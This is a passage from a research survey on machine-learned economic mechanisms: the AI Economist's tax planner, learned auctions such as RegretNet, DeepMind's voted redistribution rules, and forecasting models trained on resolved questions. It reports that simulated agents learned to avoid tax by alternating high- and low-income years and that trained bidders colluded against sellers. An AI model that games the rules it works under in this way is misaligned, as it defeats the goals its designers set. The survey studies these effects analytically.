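Other details of the model changed between the papers, so the smaller gains are not all due to the tuning. The choice of objective also affects the comparison. Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so comparing it with the planner on equality times productivity favours the planner, which was trained on that objective. On weighted utilities, with ten agents, the planner's advantage is about 2%. In one of the ten-agent worlds, the plain US schedule did about as well as the planner on equality times productivity, with no statistically significant difference.

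In the four-agent world, a standard estimate put the elasticity at about 0.87, but Saez's formula performed best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to trade. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled agent, who then buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled agents lose income even though they never reach that bracket. The formula misses this effect because it treats each person's response separately, which helps explain the remaining gain.

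### Learned tax avoidance

The agents also learned to game the tax system. The most skilled agent alternated between years of high and low income, which lowered its total tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 each year, for a total of 100. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50 + 20, or 70.

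This avoidance works only where the tax rate falls as income rises, as it did in parts of both the Saez schedule and the learned one. The agents did not do it under the US schedule, where rates rise throughout. The planner still beat the baselines despite the avoidance.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish this from tax evasion, which is impossible in their simulation because the planner observes all income. A real government would have to worry about both, and about whether a schedule that rewards uneven incomes is fair to people who can't choose when they earn.

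### The online experiment with people

In 2020 the researchers also tested a learned schedule on people in the US, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games in a version of the same world, once under each of four tax systems, in random order. Participants earned $5 plus a bonus that grew with their utility, about $11.26 on average for half an hour.

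The game people played was simpler than the simulation. The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and only building counted as labour. They also cut the income brackets to a third of their size, because people produced less than the trained agents. The tax schedule was fixed and came from the simulation without retraining. The team chose it from several that had done well there and called it the "Camelback". Its highest rates were on middle incomes.

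On equality times productivity, the Camelback did about as well as Saez's formula and was significantly better only than having no taxes. On the measure that weights utilities towards people with less money, it significantly beat all three alternatives. The first result comes from the first batch of games and the second from the second batch, each with fewer than 60 people. The researchers discarded 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection faults or inactive players. Since total income is one of the two factors in equality times productivity, that rule could also have removed games in which a tax system worked badly.

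People often blocked one another's access to materials or trapped each other in corners, which the trained agents had not learned to do. Encouragingly, a schedule learned from agents still worked reasonably well for people. But its 16% advantage over Saez did not carry over, and because the experiment with people left out trading, it could not test the effect that the researchers thought explained much of that advantage.

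### A version fitted to real data

The same group next tried to connect the method to a real country. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) modelled US COVID-19 policy instead of taxes. The agents were the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and each chose how strict its restrictions would be. The planner was the federal government, which chose a subsidy of up to $55 per person per day. Subsidies offset some of the cost of unemployment, which could lead states to accept stricter rules.

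The researchers fitted the simulator to 2020 data on restrictions, deaths and unemployment, then tested it on unseen data from the first four months of 2021. It accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths, down from 80% and 39% in the 2020 data. The test covers only one country under the policies it actually followed, and there is no record of what would have happened under the different policies the planner recommends.

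Every government in the model weighs deaths against economic output. The researchers set each government's weights to the values that would make its real choices the best ones available. By this measure, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7%, with stricter rules early on, fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and about $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion in reality. The 51 state-level governments did less well, and 18 of them were no better off than under the real policies.

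The recommended policy depended heavily on the weights given to health and the economy. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal government placed on health relative to the economy, the recommended subsidies rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion. Errors in the simulator mattered less, and the gain survived most of the errors the researchers deliberately introduced, but not the largest.

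Trott and colleagues list other limits. In their model, infections do not cross state lines and restrictions affect everyone in a state equally. The policies also benefited from hindsight, since they start in March 2020 but were trained in a simulator built from data on the whole year. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and "do not endorse using the AI policies learned in this simulation for actual policymaking". Zheng and colleagues had said the same of their tax schedules.

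### What the gain shows

The AI Economist's designers built the simulated economy and also chose the measure of success. They set the agents' skills and the labour each action takes partly to make incomes roughly match the 2018 US distribution, so that match is not evidence that the model is right. In the four-agent version, a tax on the highest incomes is in practice a tax on one agent. The agents do not invest, and the government returns all tax revenue to them as cash instead of providing schools or roads.

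The planner was also tested in the same simulated world it was trained in, which is like scoring AlphaFold on the proteins it was trained on. The 2021 scores are averages over the last 3,000 runs of training. By then the planner had adapted to that map and those agents over hundreds of millions of steps, while Saez's formula used one tuned number and the distribution of incomes.

The learned schedules also differ between simulated worlds. In the 2020 runs, the planner taxed the very highest incomes at a higher rate than either Saez's formula or the US schedule did. In the main four-agent world of the 2022 paper, its highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. Changing the map, the number of agents or the objective produced schedules that typically differed almost four times as much as schedules from repeated runs in the same setting. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that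 the method adapts to circumstances. But a finance ministry would have to know which simulated world resembles its own country before it could use any of the schedules.

Zheng and colleagues reply that Saez's formula also assumes an invented economy, and a simpler one, with a single period and no trade. Their simulation drops those assumptions, and users can replace its welfare measure with any other computable measure. They point out that specialisation, tax avoidance and the conflict between equality and output all appeared without anyone programming them. They also claim that the method avoids the Lucas critique by design, because the agents adapt to each new tax.

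This is a good answer to a defender of the formula, and it deals with part of the objection. The agents do adapt, but the researchers chose their goal and labour costs. If real people respond to taxes for other reasons, the simulation will be wrong about new policies much as old data would be. The claim in the 2020 abstract that the method "does not make use of economic modeling assumptions" is therefore too strong. The experiments do show that two-level training works and that a formula which ignores trade can lose welfare where people trade, but not how much any real tax system could improve.

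### How the AI Economist does on the four tests

The AI Economist has a perfect simulator, but the economy it simulates is invented. Rawat writes that the successes of reinforcement learning in economics remain limited by their reliance on accurate simulators. An accurate simulator for tax policy would need detailed evidence on how different kinds of people respond to tax changes. Trott and colleagues found that the available data limited how finely they could model even the pandemic. Some researchers now use language models as the simulated taxpayers, which replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with other assumptions.

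The objective, equality times productivity, is easy to compute but hard to justify. It gives no value to the richest person's last coin or to anyone's free time, and many voters would reject it for one of those reasons. A programmer can easily swap in a different formula, but somebody still has to choose one, and much can depend on that choice, as the pandemic model showed. Trott and colleagues say that real use would need input from representative stakeholders. Another approach, which researchers have tried with redistribution rules, is to let the people affected vote.

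The planner has had two outside checks, the one-step economy and the online game, but neither was a blind test like CASP. In a comparable contest for tax design, an independent group might build economies or run laboratory games with people, then have planners that were never trained in them set the taxes. Real economies would be a better test, but a country can try only one tax schedule at a time, and the results would take years to arrive and longer to interpret.

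No users were waiting for the output the way biologists had waited for protein structures. The researchers advised against using it, and in 2021 Trott and colleagues observed that policymakers had not widely adopted machine learning. Legislators would also have to defend the rates in public. A minister can justify a rate from Saez's formula by pointing to an estimate of elasticity and a judgement about how much the rich need the money, but Zheng and colleagues write that they could offer no intuitive explanation for the schedules their planner learned.

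## Learned auctions and redistribution rules

The planner in the AI Economist could see every agent's income, so no agent could lie about it. An auctioneer can't see what the goods are worth to the bidders, who often gain by hiding it. One group of researchers has trained neural networks to design auctions in which bidders have almost no reason to lie. Another group, at DeepMind, trained a network to divide a shared fund in whatever way the players would vote for. This let the players choose the goal, which the AI Economist's designers had set themselves.

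### Truthful bids and regret

Suppose three people want the same painting, which is worth £800 to Ana, £600 to Ben and £300 to Chloe, and each hands in a sealed bid. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If everyone bids what the painting is worth to them, Ana pays £800 and gains nothing. She could have won with a bid just above £600 and gained almost £200.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ana values a painting at 0.8 and Ben values it at 0.6, and each bids that amount. Ana wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2, and no other bid would gain her more. Ben could win only by bidding more than 0.8, and he would then pay 0.8 for a painting worth 0.6 to him.

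An auction is incentive compatible if every bidder does best by reporting their true value, whatever the others report. Regret measures how far an auction falls short of this, as the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay the same. In the first-price auction Ana's regret is 0.2 and the others' is zero, and in the second-price auction everyone's is zero. If the winner paid the average of the two highest bids, an honest Ana would pay 0.7 and her regret would be 0.1. The seller would earn 0.1 more than in the second-price auction, but only until Ana noticed that she could pay less by lowering her bid.

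### Myerson's auction for one item

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which incentive-compatible auction earns a seller the most from a single item, assuming the seller knows how likely each bidder is to value the item at any given amount. If each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best choice is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5.

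With three such bidders, a plain second-price auction earns 0.5 on average. A minimum price of 0.5 changes the result in two cases. In one auction out of eight, all three values are below 0.5, so the seller keeps the item and loses the 0.25 it would have earned on average. In three auctions out of eight, exactly one bidder values the item at more than 0.5 and pays 0.5 instead of an average of one third. The gain is 3/8 × 1/6 and the loss is 1/8 × 1/4, so average revenue rises by 1/32, to 0.531.

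Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained a network called MyersonNet on 1,000 sets of sample values for this auction, and it also earned 0.531. In a harder case, with five bidders whose values covered different ranges, it earned 2.305, compared with an optimum of 2.314 and 2.025 for the plain second-price auction. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers built truthfulness into the network. It converts each bid with an increasing function, then runs a second-price auction on the converted bids. The result is incentive compatible whichever increasing functions it uses, so training only had to find the most profitable ones.

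### How RegretNet learns an auction

Nobody has fully solved the same problem for two items and two bidders. It is complicated even with one buyer. If the buyer's value for each of two items is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller who charges 0.5 for each item earns 0.5 on average. Selling the items only as a pair, for about 0.82, earns about 0.544, and the best possible auction earns 0.550.

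Dütting and colleagues built a second system, RegretNet, for several items. One network takes in the bids and sets each bidder's chance of getting each item. Another sets the payments, and never charges bidders more than the value they reported for what they can expect to win. The researchers trained both on 640,000 simulated sets of values to make this number as small as possible:

−*revenue* + Σ *λ*ᵢ*R*ᵢ + (*ρ*/2)(Σ *R*ᵢ)²

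*R*ᵢ is the average regret of bidder *i*, and *λ*ᵢ and *ρ* set the penalty for it. Training calculates revenue as if everyone bids honestly, so without the penalties the network would learn to charge each winner their full value, and the three-bidder auction would seem to earn 0.75 instead of 0.531. *λ*ᵢ rises as long as regret remains, so training focuses on revenue early and on honesty later.

To measure regret, the program searches for the most profitable false bid for each bidder in each simulated auction. It starts from a false bid and adjusts it step by step to increase the bidder's gain. It then changes the networks to make that bid less profitable.

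With one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.554, above the theoretical maximum of 0.550. The learned auction could exceed that maximum only because it is not quite incentive compatible, though its measured regret was below 0.001.

### Auctions with no known optimum

In settings where the best auction is unknown, Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the best designs that earlier computer searches had found within two families of incentive-compatible auctions. Each test had two bidders and two items. In the last two rows of the table, a bidder's value for the pair could differ from the sum of the separate values by up to 1.

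| Values for each item | RegretNet's revenue | Best earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 for both bidders | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| 1 to 2 for both bidders | 2.871 | 2.765 |
| 1 to 2 for one bidder, 1 to 5 for the other | 4.270 | 4.209 |

The gains range from about 1.4% to 3.8%. Remaining regret could account for some of this, as it did in the single-buyer case, but there it added only about 0.7%. The researchers therefore think it highly unlikely that regret explains the whole gain.

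RegretNet can also handle larger problems. An older method writes the auction as a set of equations and inequalities for a standard solver. With two bidders and three items, and values rounded to five levels, this produced about four million constraints and the solver took 69 hours. RegretNet took about nine hours. It also found auctions for five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours, and these earned more than using Myerson's auction to sell the items separately or as one bundle.

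However, nobody can guarantee that a RegretNet auction has no profitable lies. Dütting and colleagues tested each bidder with 1,000 random starting lies and improved each one over 2,000 steps, but such a search can miss the best lie. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) cites later work that calculates regret exactly, which shows how large the regret is but doesn't remove it. The paper instead trains only the adjustable parts of a family of auctions in which bidding honestly is always each bidder's best strategy. This restriction may exclude more profitable designs.

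In repeated auctions, the same bidders can also learn to cooperate against the seller. *Deep mechanism design* describes a simulation in which trained bidders colluded more often in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

Parties to an agreement also rarely want to maximise a seller's revenue. States that auction fishing permits among themselves want the permits to go to whoever can use them best, not to enrich the auctioneer. An extension of the second-price auction to many items allocates them this way and keeps bids honest, but it can collect a large surplus. According to *Deep mechanism design*, researchers have trained networks to return much of that surplus to the bidders while preserving both properties. These networks are closer to a coordination tool than RegretNet is, although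 the method is much the same.

### A public fund with unequal players

An auction designer can take the seller's goal as given, but the members of a group that has to share something often want different things. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let the members vote on the rules for sharing it.

The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player always receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Every player decides how many coins to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players.

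If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to every player, including the contributor, so the group gains a net 0.6 coins while the contributor loses 0.6. If four players start with 10 coins each and all contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12. This is a coordination problem, and contributions under the equal rule fell from round to round.

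Koster and colleagues tested two other standard rules. The libertarian rule gives each player back 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule shares the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player gave. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three have 4 each and give all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and each rule divides it differently:

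| Rule | Paid to the richer player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if the others contribute everything, a richer player who puts in 5 coins gets 3.9 back. That player would lose by contributing any amount. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to give more under this rule, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose, but the richer player kept most of the original advantage. To be popular, a rule has to deal with free riding and inequality without driving the richer player to stop contributing.

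### Simulated players and simulated votes

A network needs far more games to learn from than people can play, so the researchers first built simulated players. They collected games from about 4,000 people playing under various rules, according to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained small networks to predict how many coins a player would contribute next, based on what everyone had contributed and received so far. Training took less than six hours on ordinary processors.

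They also needed to predict votes. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout they received relative to the coins they started with. The researchers turned this into a formula in which the chance of voting for rule A over rule B is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4*d*))

Here *d* is how much more the player earns in total under A than under B, divided by their coins per round, so the same gain sways a poorer player more. If A pays 4 coins more than B over the whole game, the chance of a vote for A is about 80% for a player with 4 coins a round (*d* = 1) and about 64% for a player with 10 (*d* = 0.4).

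The network that designed the rule received each player's coins and contributions for the current round and divided the fund. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning to maximise the votes it could expect from the simulated players against a rival rule. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival because it had won a simulated tournament among rules that blend the standard ones. They gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to describe and kept the network from tracking individual players.

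### How people voted

New participants then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under another rule, in random order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The chance of getting each rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The main experiment had 2,508 participants, and further groups compared the learned rule with other alternatives.

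| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish, rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The learned rule's margin over the liberal egalitarian rule is the least secure. The preprint's counts for the separate groups give a total of 53.8%, not 54.5%. In the most unequal groups, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2, the learned rule got 43.5% of the votes. Koster and colleagues reported no reliable difference between the two rules in the more unequal groups taken together.

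The human referees were 61 former players who practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote. They tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it punished free riders more harshly, returning almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

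The comparison with rational players shows why the human data mattered. The researchers trained another network in the same way, but on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When coins were unequal, it learned to pay nearly everything to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less. When all four players had the same number of coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

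### Later work at DeepMind

The first learned rule depended on the researchers' choice of a rival to train against. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removes that choice. People play under two versions of a random rule and vote between them. Simulated players learn to copy these people, and the network uses them to learn a rule that should win more votes than either version. New people then play under two versions of the new rule, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Repeating the cycle also helps because a good rule requires a good model of the players, and researchers can't observe how people behave under a new rule until they have played under it.

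DeepMind has tried objectives other than votes. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that recommends which members of a group should play together. By the end, 77.7% of choices were cooperative in groups that followed its advice, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed connections. The planner took a more conciliatory approach to uncooperative players than earlier strategies, which had cut them off from cooperative ones.

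Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied shared resources that people can use up. A planner hands out money from a pool of 200 coins to four players, who choose how much to return. Returned coins grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed its original size. When the planner hands out everything, players must return at least 71% of it to keep the pool full. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the total that players take home over the whole game, so it scores badly if the pool runs out early.

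In games with 640 people, the learned planner produced about 150% more for the players than the best of three hand-written rules, and left less inequality. That hand-written rule gave the most to players who had returned the most. Players who returned little received little, and often got stuck with nothing left to return. None of its games reached the fortieth and last round with all four players still active. The learned planner also excluded uncooperative players, but only for a few rounds at a time, and it gave more freely when the pool was fuller.

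### Endorsement outside games

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), also from DeepMind, tested endorsement as an objective for disagreements about statements and principles rather than how to divide money. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a political question. A fine-tuned language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose a draft. Members then criticised the draft and the system revised it. Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together. This is good evidence that predicted endorsement can guide a system on questions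 without a payout to count. However, participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and weren't bound by it, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep to an agreement reached this way. The system also depends on a general language model, whereas RegretNet and the networks in the investment game were purpose-built.

### Minorities, stakes and disputes about the game

A rule can win a majority vote even if it does great harm to a few people. Suppose a rule takes 10 coins from one of four players and gives 2 to each of the others. It wins by three votes to one, even though the group loses 4 coins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but think it is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority.

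The richer player also had some protection, because the others needed that player's contributions. The rule trained on rational players failed when the richer player stopped contributing. A minority that has nothing the majority needs would lack this protection, so the experiment is little guide to how it would fare. The researchers suggest adding constraints to the objective to protect particular groups. This could work, but somebody would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, and voting was meant to spare the designers such decisions.

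The stakes were also small. Participants in the investment game earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and chance decided who was rich. People who believe they earned their wealth may resent redistribution more than people who were handed extra coins. Real payments did give participants a reason to take the game seriously. The experiments are good evidence that a network can find a popular rule from people's choices, which is all the researchers needed to show, but much weaker evidence that this rule would be popular as a tax policy.

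A harder problem for diplomacy is that real parties dispute the game itself. Players in the experiment couldn't argue about whether the fund grew by a factor of 1.6, who should be a member, or whether the richer player had a right to the extra coins. States negotiating over a fishery may disagree about the size of the stock, which countries have a claim to it, and whether past catches count for or against them. Voting on the outcomes doesn't settle these disputes, because the network can only optimise within a game that someone has already defined.

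*Deep mechanism design* also warns that people who know their behaviour during training will shape the final rule may change that behaviour to influence it. One anonymous player among 4,000 could have little effect, but each of five governments could have a large one, and would have advisers looking for ways to do so.

### How learned rules do on the four tests

Neural networks that design auctions can be trained on unlimited simulated examples if the seller knows the distribution of bidders' values. Sellers often don't, because their records contain bids, which may differ from bidders' true values unless the auction is incentive compatible. The problem is harder when bidders' values are correlated, as when companies bid for the same oil field. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) presents a method for that case, but it requires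 the exact distribution of values. RegretNet, which requires only samples, came reasonably close to that method's revenue in the paper's comparison, although it may need far more training with three or more bidders.

DeepMind could pay for its data because it had invented the game. Rawat contrasts reinforcement learning researchers, who usually control the process that generates their data, with economists, who have to ask whether their records are enough to tell the true explanation from others that fit equally well. Simulated players copy what people did without showing why, so they could fail under an unfamiliar rule. The 2025 common-pool results are encouraging because simulated games closely predicted the results of real ones, even under the learned planner, which none of the people in the training data had encountered. No comparable check exists for voters or governments.

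A computer can calculate both revenue and votes. Votes are easier to defend as an objective than the AI Economist's equality times productivity, but they reflect only what a majority prefers among the rules on offer. McKee and colleagues chose cooperation as their objective and the common-pool team chose total earnings, and people who care more about equal shares could reject either.

Learned auctions are easier to test independently than redistribution rules, because an outsider can simulate new bidders and recalculate revenue and regret. Dütting and colleagues called for standard benchmarks. Exact checks are practical for small designs, taking 21 to 100 minutes for a set of ten auctions in the 2026 paper on correlated bidders. DeepMind's test of its redistribution rules on new people is stronger evidence than the AI Economist's scores in the simulation used to train it, but DeepMind designed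 the rules, the game and the test.

Sellers already run large auctions of advertising space and broadcasting rights, so learned auctions have possible users who share the objective, but redistribution rules have no such users yet. Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide what to adopt, and the 2025 review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. In the common-pool study, the researchers examined what the learned planner did and then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which matters to a politician who must defend a rule in public. The simpler rule sustained the pool about as well as the planner did, and players liked it better.

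## AI forecasting: a domain with scores and a stream of answers

Of the coordination tools, forecasting comes closest to the AlphaFold pattern, because it has plenty of examples, a score that a computer can calculate and answers that developers can't see in advance. Forecasts of world events can be checked against what happened once the date arrives, so they are easier to judge than tax schedules or redistribution rules, which have no right answer to look up.

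Much of the data comes from prediction markets. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies that traders put the chance at about 70%. Every question produces a dated series of prices and a verified outcome. Independent testing is also simpler than it was for proteins. CASP's organisers needed laboratories to keep new structures secret, but forecasting systems can be tested on events that haven't happened yet, such as next month's election, so the answers can't leak.

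Forecasts are harder to score than predictions of a protein's shape, which an experiment can measure. An event happens only once, and a 70% forecast may have been right even if the event never happened, so only the average over many questions shows which forecasters are good. The training data also goes stale, because a language model can't really forecast an election if the result was in its training text. Developers therefore want questions whose answers came out after the model was built, and each newer model makes some of the old questions useless.

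### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports 0.9 scores 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25.

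In general, if the true chance is *p*, reporting *r* costs on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first part comes from luck that no forecaster can remove. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the reported chance *r* equals the true chance *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some natural alternatives lack it. For example, if the score used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, and the true chance were 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.3. Training on that score would teach a system to exaggerate.

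Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for the results below. Scores on different sets are hard to compare, because forecasters score lower on questions with near-certain answers than on close calls.

### Learning from outcomes

Since the outcome supplies the score, developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied the method to a fairly small open language model. The training works roughly like this:

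1. The developers collect questions that have already resolved, and for each one they pick a date before the answer was known.
2. They give the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, several times over.
4. A program compares each probability with the outcome and calculates the reward, which is the Brier score with a minus sign.
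5. The program adjusts the model so that attempts that beat a baseline become more likely, then moves on to the next question.

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order. A model trained on the same question again can memorise the answer.

A common version of the training in step 5 divides each question's rewards by their spread, so that all questions carry similar weight. With this division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

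Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out why in *ALPHABET*. Suppose the model's attempts cluster around 0.7, the true chance. If the event happens, the attempts are all nearly right and their scores differ little. If it doesn't happen, the scores differ more than twice as much. Dividing by the spread therefore makes training updates smaller when the event doesn't happen and larger when it does. By their formula, training would push this model towards about 0.84, and once it got there, towards more than 0.9. Training can therefore make a model overconfident even when the scoring rule rewards reporting the true chance.

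### Keeping the future out of the training

A model that learns from old forecasting questions can accidentally have access to the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of leak. In feature leakage, developers give the model material that contains information from after the forecast date, such as a web page updated since then. In parametric leakage, the model's original training data included the outcome.

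A third problem is that a question such as "Will the minister resign before the end of 2027?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Among resolved questions collected in 2026, all those of this type will have come out yes, and a model could score well just by learning this pattern. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept a question in their test only if its original closing date had passed by the time they built the dataset. They also made sure that every forecast date in the test fell after the last training question had resolved, and used another AI model to look for news stories that revealed the answer.

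The problem is harder in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), because the model searches the web during training. The researchers blocked prediction-market sites, discarded results dated after the forecast date, and had a second model judge whether each remaining page revealed the outcome. Every question also had a forecast date after the release of the model they trained.

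These filters can leave a model with outdated evidence. In one of the published examples, the trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and one of its searches returned a single article from August 2024. The model answered 20% and no meeting took place, so this counts as a good forecast, although the evidence behind it was nearly two years old.

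### What training on outcomes achieved

Turtel and colleagues started with 10,000 questions from Polymarket. In a second round they added 100,000 synthetic questions, written and answered by software from the company Lightning Rod Labs. They tested the trained model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, averaging seven of its forecasts for each.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
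| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how much stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies. If events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the forecaster is badly calibrated. The trained model beat o1, a much larger general model, on both measures. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

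The synthetic questions may have contributed less than their number suggests. The best model trained on the 10,000 real questions alone scored 0.199. Adding the synthetic questions and averaging seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had each model bet one share on every test question, buying when its probability was above the market price and selling when it was below. The trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39. A model's forecasts can be less accurate than the market's overall and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect.

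In October 2026 Afifi and colleagues reported a similar result with far fewer questions. They trained a model on 2,113 questions from Polymarket and let it decide what to search for and which pages to read, so the reward shaped its research as well as its final answer. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a general Anthropic model that was no longer the company's newest. This is a tie, since Turtel's test had nearly five times as many questions and its score still had a margin of error of about 0.012 either way, six times the size of this gap.

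Both figures are also slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The researchers made the test hard by keeping only questions that the market had priced between 10% and 90% and hiding the price from the models. The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions. The study therefore shows that training can bring a small model level with a much more expensive one, at about one cent per question instead of 24, but not that either model was much use for forecasting these events without the market price. Training brought clearer gains in the small model's calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions it failed to answer, which fell from about a fifth to almost none.

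Ye and colleagues ask for forecasts of each event on several dates before it resolves, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. They divide a forecaster's error into the part caused by failing to find evidence and the part caused by drawing the wrong probability from the evidence it had. Training reduced both. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, their model improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771.

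### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Backtests on old questions always leave some doubt about leaks. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a live test called ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. A program uses published data series to generate half of the questions, such as whether expected inflation will have risen by a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

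The Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered different questions, so it adjusts everyone's Brier score for question difficulty. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to twenty-second in a year. Based on a linear extrapolation of past progress, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

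The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came a few months before that date. Chance could easily explain the difference between the superforecasters and the best system, from the company Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41). It could also explain the differences for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, though less easily (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It is a scaffold in which several language models break the question into parts, search for recent news and make separate forecasts, and another model combines the forecasts.

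Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the Institute described its results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". The superforecasters had last made predictions for the Institute in 2024, and it planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

### Newer contests with people

More recently, the forecasting website Metaculus has several times given the same questions to a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best AI bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the Pros, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means a draw, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

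| Round | Bots against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in both 2026 rounds was too small to distinguish from luck. But people held the top four individual places in the summer round, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, so only the best systems came close to the Pros.

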